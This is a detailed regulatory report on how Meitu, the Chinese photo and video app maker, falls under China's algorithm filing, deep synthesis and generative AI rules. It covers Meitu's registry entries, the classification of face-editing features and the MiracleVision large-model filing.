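# Meitu's algorithm filings under China's recommendation and deep synthesis rules

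## The algorithm registry of 2022 and what it asked of Meitu

An algorithm filing (*suanfa bei'an*) is a company's description of an algorithm used in one of its online services. The company submits it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which numbers each accepted filing and publishes lists of them. China has required these filings since 1 March 2022, at first under rules on recommendation algorithms. Separate rules on synthetic media and generative AI followed in 2023. All three sets of rules apply to parts of the business of Meitu, which makes photo and video editing apps.

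Meitu was founded in 2008, is based in Xiamen in southeast China, and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Meitu's *2025 Annual Report* lists its core leisure products as the Meitu app, for retouching photos and portraits, BeautyCam, a camera with built-in filters and make-up effects, and Wink, a video editor. A smaller group of tools is for people who edit for work, including Designkit for online merchants and Kaipai for talking-head videos. In December 2025 the apps had 276 million monthly users, 175 million of them in mainland China, and 16.91 million paying subscribers. Revenue for the year was RMB 3.86 billion. Meitu's privacy policies and an App Store listing name several legal entities. For the selfie app SelfieCity (潮自拍), Meitu's *隐私政策* (2024), its Chinese privacy policy, names 厦门美图网科技有限公司 (Xiamen Meitu Network Technology) as operator, with three affiliates, 厦门鸿天创视科技有限公司, 厦门美图之家科技有限公司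 and 厦门美图移动科技有限公司. The English text of Meitu's *Privacy Policy* (2026) for Kaipai names Xiamen Meitu Technology Co., Ltd., which is also the App Store seller of Meitu's *BeautyCam-AI Photo Editor*. BeautyCam's English-language policy (Meitu, 2025) names Meitu (China) Limited.

The names matter because the CAC lists filings by legal entity, in Chinese. "Xiamen Meitu Technology" could be a translation of more than one of the Chinese names, and a search for the brand name, 美图, would miss 鸿天创视.

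### Which algorithms, and which services

The 2022 rules are the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*, 2021). The CAC issued them jointly with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, traces them to the rise of Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader and so weakened the Communist Party's hold on what people read. Photo editing had little to do with the rules' origin. Drafters later added protections for delivery workers and shoppers.

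Article 2 covers five types of algorithm, a wider scope than the word "recommendation" suggests. The lawyers Wang and Yang define each type in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, an article on AI compliance in practice. The table pairs their definitions with examples from the CAC's first published list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), which has 30 entries.

| Type | What the algorithm does | Entries, August 2022 | Example |
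|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and synthesis | Generates or edits text, images, speech or video, or helps to | 2 | Kuaishou's short-video editing |
| Personalised push | Distributes content by a user's attributes or behaviour | 17 | Douyin's recommendations |
| Ranking and selection | Sets or adjusts the order of content | 4 | Weibo's hot-search list |
| Search and filtering | Matches content to a query, or screens it by set conditions | 4 | Baidu's content-safety check |
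| Scheduling and decision-making | Matches supply to demand, plans routes | 3 | Meituan's matching of orders to couriers |

The first row is closest to Meitu's business. Kuaishou, a short-video company, filed an algorithm that uses generative models to edit and regenerate pictures and videos its users upload, changing their attributes or style. DingTalk, a workplace messaging app, filed an ordinary speech-to-text algorithm under the same type. An image editor could therefore fall within the registry from the start, before the CAC gave "deep synthesis" (its term for algorithmic generation and editing of media) its own rules and lists.

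Article 24 requires a filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", so running one of the five types is not enough by itself. The Provisions don't define that phrase, but a separate CAC regulation on security assessments, which Wang and Yang set out, does. The first part of the definition covers services that run forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing or mini-programs, or that include such a function. The second part covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to a particular action.

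How far does this reach? Wang and Yang advise companies to read it broadly: any service that provides information to the public may count. Their firm helps clients with filings, so caution comes naturally to it, but at least one local government goes further. In a Guangzhou city guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the main text drops the condition and tells every company that uses recommendation algorithms to serve users in China that it must file. (A drafting comment, still attached to the document, quotes Article 24 with the condition in it.)

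Whether Meitu met the test probably varies by product. A tool that just retouches pictures and saves them to the phone would meet it only on the broad reading. But Meitu's apps have also had social functions. In the SelfieCity policy, Meitu warns that deleting a Meitu account erases the user's followers, published works, comments and likes across all Meitu products, and an older policy from 2018 describes public forums and live streaming on Meipai, its video app. The regulation lists functions like these. Any Meitu app that had them in 2022, and used one of the five types of algorithm to run them, would have had trouble arguing that it fell outside the rules.

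### A filing from start to finish

Under Article 24 of the 2022 text, a provider must enter its details in the CAC's online filing system within ten working days of starting to offer the service, so a company could launch a new feed before filing. The provider must submit its name, the service's form and field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public.

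In practice, the system takes these in stages. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, explains the stages using a deep synthesis filing as its example, and the Guangzhou guide gives the same order for algorithm filings generally.

The company first uploads a table on how it carries out its responsibility for algorithm security, naming the department in charge and its internal policies on self-assessment, monitoring, violations, emergencies and ethical review. CAC staff must approve this before the company can continue. Zhong Lun explains that a group whose subsidiaries share an algorithm can choose the subsidiary that controls it as the filing entity. If a different subsidiary holds the product's ordinary internet registration (the ICP filing), the CAC may want the relationship explained. The company named in an app's privacy policy may therefore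 differ from the one named in the registry, which is a practical difficulty for a group arranged like Meitu.

The company next provides information about the algorithm, which is most of the work. The self-assessment report describes the workflow, the data, the model and the "intervention strategies", meaning the ways staff can override the algorithm's output. It then covers how the service uses the algorithm, the risks, the controls in place and the company's conclusions about the algorithm's safety. The company submits the proposed public text with this report. In the last stage, it links the algorithm to particular products and functions. The Guangzhou guide also lists a signed letter of commitment.

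Under Article 25, the national or provincial regulator has thirty working days in which it must either register a complete filing, issue a number and publish it, or refuse an incomplete one and give reasons. As written, this is a check for completeness, with no power to reject an algorithm on its merits. In practice the process appears less mechanical, as Zhong Lun reports that filings can take more than two months because of repeated rounds of revision. Chinese lawyers still dispute what kind of legal act the filing is, and Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that this uncertainty has itself made the system harder to put into effect.

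Parts of the filing number can be decoded. Kuaishou's editing algorithm, for example, has the number 网信算备110108413760701220011号. In all 30 entries of August 2022, the first two digits indicate the company's province or city (11 for Beijing, 31 for Shanghai). The fifteenth digit indicates the type of algorithm, following the order in Article 2 (1 for generation and synthesis, 2 for personalised push). The "22" after it is presumably the year. Under Article 26, the company must then display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public information.

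After filing, a company must report any change to the filed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of shutting the service down. Article 27 separately requires services that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment.

The penalties are light for a company of Meitu's size. Article 31 provides for a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the fault if a company fails to file or to display its filing number. The authorities can suspend the company's information updates and fine it between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000 only if it refuses or the case is serious. Meitu takes in more than the maximum fine every fifteen minutes at its 2025 rate of revenue, so the suspension could hurt it more. Under Article 33, a company that obtained its filing through concealment or false documents loses it, and in serious cases faces the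 same suspension and range of fines. App stores also put pressure on companies to file, but Wang and Yang write that, as of August 2024, the large Chinese stores demanded a filing only from apps with deep synthesis or generative AI and let other recommendation algorithms through without one.

These duties still apply alongside the newer rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an April 2026 survey of Chinese AI regulation, lists the 2022 Provisions first among the rules in force, with the filing and the security assessment first among their requirements.

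### What the public sees

Sheehan calls the registry a cornerstone of China's AI governance and says it takes in basic information about the algorithm and the company's own security assessment. The public can see a version of the basic information. Each row of the August 2022 list gives the algorithm's name, its type, the legal entity, the product, a sentence or two on its main use and the filing number.

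A company's own notice can give much more detail than its entry on the list. The list entry for the video site Youku (优酷) states that it recommends videos using a user's basic information and history. In its public notice, which carries the same filing number, Youku specifies gender, age and region, along with viewing and search records. It also discloses that it uses the predicted preferences to push content and commercial messages in other companies' apps, which the list entry does not mention.

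The filing includes a self-assessment report and, as a separate item, the text "to be made public". The public text covers only the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, and where and why the company uses it. The self-assessment report, which covers data, models, risks and manual intervention, goes to the regulator. The Provisions do not declare the report secret, but Article 29 requires the bodies and staff who take part in security assessments and inspections to keep trade secrets confidential. It is uncertain how much detail the regulator sees. When the first list came out, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing (2)* (2022) noted that the list revealed no code and that it was unclear how much companies had shown officials in private. Liu criticises the arrangement for its vague limits on what a filing must contain and its lack of a working mechanism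 for disclosure.

A registry entry shows which company filed which algorithm for which product, and roughly what the algorithm does, but not whether the algorithm is safe or what the company told the CAC about its risks.

### Meitu and the recommendation lists

No Meitu company appears among the 30 entries of August 2022, and the Chinese privacy policy for SelfieCity gives no algorithm filing number. (The Meituan on the list, 美团, is a delivery company.)

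Neither fact is strong evidence that Meitu did not file. The first list covered only 24 companies, all with consumer services, and Linklaters, in *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, took it as a sign that many of the sector's major players had been the first to comply. More lists followed, including one of 39 algorithms that Digital Policy Alert dates to April 2023. By Wang and Yang's count, the CAC had published 448 filings in eight lists by August 2024. An algorithm missing from the first list may still have been filed. Youku's notice, for example, displays a filing number for a search algorithm that is not on the August 2022 list. Article 26 calls for companies to display the number prominently in the app or on the website, so a company can comply without putting it in its privacy policy.

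Meitu has published little about its own use of recommendation algorithms. In its annual report, Meitu promises to keep improving its "recommendation capabilities" so that users find more functions, but this refers to growth abroad, where the Chinese filing duty does not apply. Under the SelfieCity policy, users can turn off personalised advertising, which fits the right to opt out in Article 17. But as Meitu describes the process, it passes de-identified data to advertisers and to ad networks such as 穿山甲 (Pangle), and the advertisers' automated systems decide whether to send an advertisement. Meitu may therefore not be responsible for filing the algorithm that makes this decision.

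## The deep synthesis rules of 2023 and Meitu's image-editing entries

The 2022 rules cover image editing only as one of five types of "recommendation", but the next set deals with it directly. On 25 November 2022 the CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Services (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*), which took effect on 10 January 2023. Their definition of deep synthesis covers face swaps and cloned voices, and also includes much of what a photo app does to a selfie. It is therefore broader than "deepfakes", which the newspaper Global Times gives as another word for deep synthesis in *Nation lists 41 generative AI development trends* (2023).

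### What counts as deep synthesis

Article 23 defines deep synthesis technology as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other "generation and synthesis" algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It then gives an open-ended list of examples. For pictures and video, it lists face generation, face replacement, attribute editing, face manipulation and posture manipulation under biometric features, and image generation, enhancement and restoration under non-biometric features. Other entries cover text, speech, music and other sound, digital people, and virtual scenes.

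The definition depends on the kind of algorithm as well as the result. A simple filter that smooths skin by averaging neighbouring pixels involves no deep learning, and a company could argue that it falls outside the Provisions. Face reshaping is harder to classify. ZEGO, which sells beauty effects to app developers, describes its face-slimming and eye-enlarging tools as based on the detection of key points on the face and a 3D model. Such a tool may use a neural network to find the face and ordinary geometry to stretch it. Article 23 does not specify whether the whole tool would then count as using a generation and synthesis algorithm, though the drafters' choice of "face manipulation" as an example suggests that they wanted to include such tools.

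Article 23 also distinguishes service providers, which offer deep synthesis to users, from technical supporters, which supply the technology behind those services. The Meitu group could include both. Meitu describes its research arm, MT Lab, as the company's algorithm hub, with more than 100 million calls a day from products including the Meitu app and BeautyCam. If one Meitu company develops the model and another runs the app, the definitions don't exempt the developer just because the companies are related.

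### The duties

Under Article 19, service providers that meet the public-opinion test must file their algorithms through the 2022 procedure. Technical supporters must do so "by reference to" that rule. It is unclear whether this phrase means that only technical supporters that meet the test must file, or that all of them must. Xie, Ren and Zhou apply the test to both roles. Digital Policy Alert, in *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, mentions the test only for providers and adds that technical supporters must also follow the procedures. The question matters little for Meitu's social apps, but a good deal for any Meitu company that only licenses a retouching algorithm to other businesses. Providers and technical supporters must both display their filing numbers, as under the 2022 rules.

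Some of the other duties relevant to a beauty app apply regardless of the public-opinion test, so a company that never has to file may still have to meet several of them.

Article 14 requires a company that offers a tool for editing faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. This is a formality for a selfie, since the user is also the subject. For a group photo, the user needs the consent of the other people in it, but the article does not require the company to check that they gave it.

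Article 15 requires a security assessment of models, templates and other tools that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information. The company can do this itself or hire a professional body. Including templates matters for an app like Meitu's, where a user may apply a ready-made effect without interacting directly with the underlying model. The article also covers tools for editing objects or scenes that might affect national security or the national image. Article 20 separately requires an assessment when a provider launches a new product or function that meets the public-opinion test.

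Article 16 of the deep synthesis rules requires a provider to add a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use to everything its service generates or edits, and to keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label when the result could confuse or mislead the public and the service belongs to one of five groups. One group covers services that generate pictures of people or edit them in ways that "significantly" change a person's identity features. For other deep synthesis services, Article 17 only requires the provider to offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

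Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or hide these labels by technical means. This could be awkward for Meitu, which advertises the AI removal tool in its desktop editor as a quick way to erase watermarks, text and logos. The tool has plenty of lawful uses, and the ban covers only deep synthesis labels. But a user could presumably use it to erase a visible AI label, and Article 18 does not address the company that made the tool.

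China adopted separate labelling measures in 2025, and regulators have since begun enforcing labelling requirements. According to GMT8 Press's *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), the CAC found in April 2026 that three services had not properly labelled AI-generated content: the Cat Box app, the Instant Dream AI website and the video editor CapCut (剪映), which competes directly with Meitu's Wink. Local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections and issued warnings.

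Article 10 also requires providers to review, by machine or by hand, both the material users put in and the results that come out, and to report illegal content. Under Article 9, they must verify users' real identities before letting them publish. Article 10 still applies to an editor that only saves pictures to the phone, although the ban on publishing by unverified users does not.

### Smoothing, reshaping, replacing and restoring a face

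The table applies these articles to four common edits. The Provisions do not mention beauty editing, so the table is an interpretation of the text.

| Edit | Closest example in Article 23 | Consent prompt and security assessment | Conspicuous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin smoothing | Attribute editing (biometric) or image enhancement (non-biometric) | Only if it counts as editing the face | Probably not |
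| Face reshaping | Face manipulation | Yes, if the tool is deep synthesis at all | Depends on whether the change is "significant" |
| Face replacement | Face replacement, by name | Yes | Yes, where the result could mislead the public |
| Image restoration | Image restoration, by name (non-biometric) | No for scenery or text; unclear for faces | Probably not, unless the model redraws a face |

Face replacement is easy to classify because Articles 17 and 23 both name it, and putting one person's features on another's picture changes identity features under any interpretation. A provider could still argue that nobody would mistake an obviously comic swap for a real photograph.

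Skin smoothing, at the other end, changes the texture of a face but not its proportions, so a person's friends would still recognize them. The main difficulty is whether it counts as biometric editing. If smoothing is attribute editing, the provider needs a consent prompt and a security assessment, but if it is image enhancement, the provider probably needs neither. The wording makes this harder to settle, because Articles 14 and 15 refer to biometric *identification information* (生物识别信息), with faces and voices as examples, while Article 23 refers to biometric *features* (生物特征). Smoothed skin could count as a changed facial feature even if the information that identifies the person stays the same.

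Reshaping is the hardest of the four, and probably the most important for Meitu. Article 17 lists face manipulation alongside face replacement, which suggests that every face-manipulation service needs a conspicuous label if its results could mislead. But the Chinese phrase can also be read as covering only edits that "significantly change a person's identity features", in which case a slightly narrower jaw would need no label. The Provisions set no threshold for "significantly" and offer no way to measure it. A company could test whether acquaintances would still recognise the person, or whether face-recognition software would still match the two pictures, but these tests could give different results. Article 17 also regulates services, while the size of the change depends on how far the user drags a slider. A company has to label every use, label edits above a setting it chooses, or decide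 that its slider never changes a face enough to need a label.

Companies that sell these tools differ on where cosmetic editing stops. ZEGO puts smoothing, whitening and blemish removal in one product category and reshaping in another. Tencent Cloud's *Face Effects* groups smoothing, face slimming, eye enlarging and reshaping as "face beautification", and treats changes of gender and age as separate functions. Tencent Cloud's grouping is closer to the distinction between improving a face and changing whose face it seems to be, which is roughly the distinction that matters under Article 17. Neither company presents its categories as a legal classification.

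Changing someone's age or gender fits best under attribute editing in Article 23. The examples in Article 17 don't include attribute editing, although such a change can alter a person's apparent identity far more than face slimming does. Article 17's general wording about identity features would probably still cover it.

How image restoration is classified depends on the picture. Article 23 treats restoration as non-biometric, and sharpening a faded landscape easily fits that category. But Meitu's AI enhancer also works on portraits. When a model sharpens a badly blurred face, it has to fill in detail that the photograph does not contain, and the eyes or mouth it produces may not match the sitter's. Restoration then starts to resemble face generation. Article 17's catch-all for services that generate or significantly change content could also apply.

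### Meitu on the first list

The CAC published its first list of deep synthesis filings on 20 June 2023. The law firm Han Kun's digest of new regulations for that month gives the announcement's formal title as *国家互联网信息办公室关于发布深度合成服务算法备案信息的公告*. The list had 41 algorithms, and *首批算法备案清单发布* (Jin, 2023), a weekly note for the brokerage Huaan Securities, puts the number of companies at 26.

Global Times names Meitu among the developers on the list, alongside Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and iFlytek. Jin identifies Meitu's algorithm as 图像深度合成类算法 ("image deep synthesis algorithm"). Jin's account is a broker's note, not the official list, and may have shortened the name, but the two sources agree that Meitu was included and that the total was 41.

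| Detail | Status |
|---|---|
| List | First deep synthesis list, 20 June 2023 |
| Company | Meitu; legal entity unconfirmed |
| Algorithm | 图像深度合成类算法, as Jin gives it |
| Role (provider or technical supporter) | Unconfirmed |
| Product | Unconfirmed |
| Stated use | Unconfirmed |
| Filing number | Unconfirmed |
| Later image or video entries | None confirmed, none ruled out |

The unconfirmed details matter because "image deep synthesis" could describe a face retoucher, a cartoon filter, a text-to-image model or all three. The official entries are more specific about use. According to Global Times, the entry for the video app Doupai describes an algorithm that fuses a user's uploaded picture with a particular image of a person to produce pictures and videos with the user's facial features. A similar description for Meitu would clarify most of what the name covers.

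It would also help to know the role under which Meitu filed. Zhang (2023), in *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*, explains that "service provider" filings were mainly for apps aimed at individuals, while "technical supporter" filings were mostly for services sold to businesses. A company could file under both. For example, iFlytek filed its voice recognition as a provider and its Spark language model as a technical supporter. Meitu's best-known products are consumer apps, so the provider role is more likely, but this is a guess based on its business.

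厦门鸿天创视科技有限公司 (Xiamen Hongtian Chuangshi Technology) is a good candidate for the legal entity in the official row, since Meitu identifies it in a complaints notice as the company behind the Meitu app (美图秀秀). If the August 2022 numbering pattern still held, the filing number would begin with 35, the code for Fujian province, and its fifteenth digit would be 1, the code for generation and synthesis.

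The neighbouring entries suggest how companies understood the new rules. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, is listed as a technical supporter for an algorithm whose name Zhang translates as "smart make-up effects". Jin gives the name as 智能美化特效, which is closer to "smart beautification effects". So at least one other company thought cosmetic effects belonged in the registry, and the CAC accepted its filing. This doesn't prove that filing was compulsory, since a cautious company may file without needing to.

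Many of the other entries were even more mundane. Jin lists the virtual backgrounds in Tencent's meeting software, Meituan's customer-service bots, and DingTalk's tools for translation and for reading text in images. Two entries, Kuaishou's algorithm for generating and editing short videos and DingTalk's speech recognition, resemble entries on the recommendation list of August 2022. They may be the same algorithms under a new heading, though similar names can't establish that. A photo retoucher doesn't seem out of place on a list of deep synthesis services that includes text recognition.

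Investors do not seem to have placed much value on the filing itself. Meitu's shares rose 41% in the week the list came out, but shares in Tencent, Baidu and Kuaishou, which were also on the list, fell. A better explanation for Meitu's rise is that the company launched seven products on 19 June, including its image-generation model, MiracleVision (Meitu, 2023).

### The later lists

The same launch is a reason to expect more Meitu filings, because its seven products included WinkStudio, a desktop video editor, and DreamAvatar, which generates digital images of people. A filing for image synthesis might not cover video. If these services opened to the Chinese public that summer and met the public-opinion test, Meitu had to file for them or update an existing filing within the usual ten working days. The next place to look is the CAC's second list, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 1 September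 2023, followed by the third, of 5 January 2024.

After that the lists grew quickly. Feng (2024) reports in the *South China Morning Post* that there were 266 entries in February 2024, 394 in April, 492 in June and 487 in August. The four lists total 1,639 filings, about forty times the size of the first list. The August list included foreign firms such as the computer maker HP.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) counts 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities in the whole registry, including recommendation algorithms, as of November 2025. About two-thirds of the algorithms related to generative AI. The paper finds that 76% of the entities had registered only one algorithm, and infers that most participants are small. The registry counts legal entities rather than corporate groups, which weakens that inference. Meitu's policies,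 for example, name at least five companies, and if each had filed once, the group would be counted as five small participants.

For the same reason, Meitu may have more entries than the one confirmed. It has added more editing products since June 2023, and several fit Article 23 at least as well as the original did.

### App stores as enforcers

Article 13 may be the most effective sanction in the Provisions for a company that depends on app downloads. It requires app stores to check that deep synthesis apps have completed their security assessments and filings, and to refuse, warn, suspend or remove those that break the rules. The Provisions set no fines of their own, but Article 22 refers to penalties in other laws. Article 21 lets the authorities order a company to suspend updates, new registrations or other services if they find a serious information-security risk.

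App stores began to act within weeks of the first list. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) describes how a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023. The store told developers in a notice that deep synthesis technology had to meet licensing requirements in China, and advised them to get professional help in complying with the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

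The removals were an imperfect example of a store enforcing the filing duty. The notice referred to a permit from the industry ministry, but the Provisions create no such permit, and the filings that Article 13 requires stores to check go to the CAC. The removed apps also gave Chinese users access to a foreign chatbot, a problem that Meitu's retouching tools did not have. Still, the store had cited the Provisions as grounds for removal, so any developer whose app edited faces with AI now had a commercial reason to have a filing number ready. Meitu had been on the list for six weeks by then.

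## The large-model filing and how it relates to the earlier entries

A third set of rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), took effect on 15 August 2023, two weeks after those removals. The CAC and six other national bodies had issued them in July, three months after publishing a draft. Zou and Zhang (2025) explain in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the draft was stricter and would have required providers to fine-tune a model within three months of discovering unlawful content.

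The final Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that only develop the technology or use it internally. Meitu therefore became subject to them when it offered MiracleVision to Chinese users.

### How a separate filing developed

Article 17 requires the provider of a generative AI service that meets the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms under the 2022 Provisions, according to the unofficial English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The article doesn't mention filing a model. Read literally, it required Meitu to carry out an assessment and add or amend an entry in a registry where it was already listed.

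In August 2023 the lawyers Xie and Zhao called the algorithm filing and the security assessment the core requirements for generative AI. By April 2026 Xie described the duty differently, writing in a survey of the rules with Ren and Zhou that a provider must carry out a security assessment and file or register the generative AI *service*. The change seems to have come from administrative practice, since the Guangzhou guide still quotes Article 17 as the legal basis for the "large-model filing" (大模型备案).

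Under the guide, a company asks its provincial cyberspace office for the filing form, prepares the documents, runs its own evaluation and sets up test accounts. The provincial office then checks the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company must revise the documents or adjust the model before it applies again. If it passes, the provincial office sends the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that fails at the national stage has to redo the filing.

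The large-model filing is much more demanding than an algorithm filing. The company must describe its training data and content review, and submit its data annotation rules, service agreement, privacy policy, blocked keywords and the questions it uses to test the model. It must also provide two kinds of test account, one with the company's added moderation and one without. The guide gives no reason for this, but the unmoderated account would show reviewers what the model produces before filtering.

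Technical standards fill in some of what the Measures leave open. On 29 February 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued TC260-003, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. Zou and Zhang explain that it covers training data, the model, the provider's security measures and the security assessment, and that regulators can use it as a reference when judging a service. Meitu dates MiracleVision's filing to January 2024, before the committee issued this document.

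A company that uses someone else's model may qualify for a lighter procedure, the generative AI registration (*dengji*, 登记). It covers public services that directly call a model that has already passed the large-model filing, through an API or by other means. Under the Guangzhou guide, these companies don't have to submit the security assessment report, but the other required materials are the same. Successful applicants receive a "launch number" instead of a filing number. The guide describes provincial and national review for both procedures together, so it is unclear whether a registration needs both. According to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), the CAC had 439 filed services at the end of June 2025, while local offices had recorded 233 applications that call filed models. This suggests that registrations are mainly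 a local matter.

The table compares the two filings.

| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 24 of the 2022 Provisions; Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules | Article 17 of the Interim Measures, with much of the procedure developed in practice |
| What the company files | An algorithm, linked to its products | A generative AI service and the model behind it |
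| Reviewer | National or provincial regulator, through the CAC's online system | Provincial office, then the CAC |
| Main documents | Algorithm-security responsibilities, self-assessment report, text for publication | Filing form, security assessment report, annotation rules, blocked keywords, test questions, user terms |
| Tests | The Guangzhou guide lists none by the regulator | Provincial safety test, then national technical review |
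| Time | Thirty working days in the rules; two months or more in lawyers' accounts | The Guangzhou guide gives no time limit |
| Published list | Algorithms, with the company, product and use | Generative AI services |
| Effect | A number that the company must display | A number and, in practice, clearance to operate |

### A record or an approval?

Both procedures are legally filings. Article 23 of the Interim Measures separately covers "administrative permits", which a provider needs only where other laws or administrative regulations require them.

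News reports often describe the algorithm filing as an approval. Feng (2024), in *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, calls the deep synthesis lists "whitelists". But the same article quotes Cai Peng, a partner at Zhong Lun, describing a process of about two months in which companies file documents and revise them at the CAC's request. If the CAC can keep asking for revisions, it has some power over when a company finishes. However, Cai describes only paperwork, and nothing in his account suggests that officials test the algorithm. His two-month figure is not an estimate for large models.

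"Approval" is a much better description of the large-model filing, because officials can fail a service over how its model behaves and make the company change it. The Guangzhou guide's term for the provincial stage is 审批, the ordinary word for official examination and approval. *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025), which is in English, describes a Mercedes-Benz model as "approved for operation" after several national authorities had reviewed it.

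The English terms are too inconsistent to show which procedure a model went through. In August 2024, TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024) reported a CAC official's count of models that had "received approval" to serve the public. Yicai Global (2024) reported a similar count that week and called the models "registered". The Chinese terms are clearer because 备案 means the filing and 登记 means the lighter registration.

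The written rules fall short of a full approval requirement. Article 17 sets no deadline for filing and does not explicitly require a service to wait for its number before opening. The Measures also set no fines of their own. Where other laws don't already provide a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct the fault. They can then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

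### MiracleVision before and after its filing

*一家上市企业，在AI浪潮中复苏*, a 2024 *Fujian Daily* profile, reports that Meitu started on the model shortly before the Spring Festival of 2023, when its founder, Wu Xinhong, assembled a team of more than 20 people. At the launch on 19 June, Meitu described the model as the foundation for its whole product line.

The next day, the CAC published its first deep synthesis list, which included Meitu's "image deep synthesis algorithm". This algorithm is probably not MiracleVision, because filings can take weeks to process and Meitu likely submitted this one before it launched the model. Meitu also had other generative features to file. Its *截至2023年12月31日止年度年度業績公告及自股份溢價賬派付末期股息* (2024), the Chinese results announcement, mentions an AI drawing feature that became popular in late 2022. Still, Meitu could have filed MiracleVision before releasing it.

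DreamAvatar launched at the end of August 2023. On 9 October, Meitu announced version 3.0 of the model, which could extend a picture beyond its edges, alter selected areas and improve image quality. Users could try it through WHEE, an image-creation tool that had already generated more than 5.5 million AI effects. On 5 December, Meitu announced version 4.0, which added vector graphics and the generation of video from text, photographs or other video. At the same time, Meitu released a mobile version of WHEE in app stores and opened the model's commercial API.

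Meitu writes in its 2024 results announcement (2025) that MiracleVision "was registered" under the Interim Measures in January 2024. That was about seven months after the model's launch and five months after the Measures took effect. Meitu has not said when it applied, so these intervals can't be used to tell how long the review took.

The dates alone don't establish that Meitu offered the model to the public too early. WHEE was launched before the Measures took effect, Article 17 has no pre-launch deadline, and Meitu already had a deep synthesis filing. Some of the services may also have restricted who could use them. But if WHEE was open to the mainland public that autumn, regulators apparently tolerated a running service whose large-model filing was incomplete. The filing date fits better with Meitu's larger rollout, since the company had planned to bring version 4.0 to the Meitu app,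 BeautyCam, Wink and other products from January 2024.

Meitu announced the filing in its results announcement of 15 March 2024, which describes the model as "successfully registered" and accessible in all Meitu products. Business customers could also use it through an API, a software development kit or an online service, or have models trained for them. The chairman's letter in the Chinese results announcement of the same day describes the model's image and video functions and a blind test involving more than 600 designers and users, but doesn't mention the filing.

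"Registered" here almost certainly means the large-model filing. The lighter registration is for services that call an already filed model, while Meitu describes MiracleVision as its own. *Meitu Achieves a Net Profit of CNY 370 Million in 2023* (Liao, 2024) also reports that the model "has been filed". The English word "registered" alone is weak evidence because it can refer to either procedure. For example, the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counts more than 200 "registered" models separately from 147 "registered" product applications.

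The official entry would settle the point, but its exact date, number and legal entity are still unconfirmed. The Chinese results announcement calls the model 奇想智能, while *Fujian Daily* calls it 美图奇想大模型, so the shared characters 奇想 are the safest search term. The CAC publishes additions in batches. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025) records a list for September and October 2025 that was published on 11 November.

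### What the new filing left in place

A large-model filing does not remove the need for algorithm filings. Article 17 refers to the 2022 procedure, and the Guangzhou guide treats the two filings as separate applications. Both can matter for a single app, as with Meitu's products.

In its Chinese results announcement, Meitu attributes text-to-image, image-to-image and image-to-video generation to MiracleVision. It describes face adjustment and virtual make-up separately, as functions that use face recognition, image segmentation and video enhancement. These editing tools could fall under the deep synthesis rules even if they do not use the generative model. A MiracleVision feature that improves the quality of an existing photograph is harder to classify, because it counts as deep synthesis and may also count as generative AI.

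In the same announcement, Meitu writes that it uses personalised algorithmic recommendations to help win back lapsed users and convert new subscribers. If such a system ran in a mainland service that met the public-opinion test, the 2022 rules would also apply to it. One Meitu app could therefore depend on a recommendation filing, a deep synthesis filing and a large-model filing, possibly under different Meitu companies.

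It is unclear whether Meitu made a new algorithm filing for MiracleVision or amended its entry from June 2023. Article 17 requires providers to update and cancel filings as well as make them. The model had gained video generation by the time Meitu completed the large-model filing, so an algorithm entry that described only image synthesis would have been incomplete.

### Agents that choose between models

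MiracleVision now supplies only part of what Meitu's users see. In Meitu's *Annual Report 2025*, Wu describes AI agents that break a request into parts and select the most suitable model from MiracleVision, open-source models Meitu has fine-tuned, and outside models accessed by API. Meitu launched its agent platform, RoboNeo, in July 2025 and has since added agents to Designkit and Kaipai.

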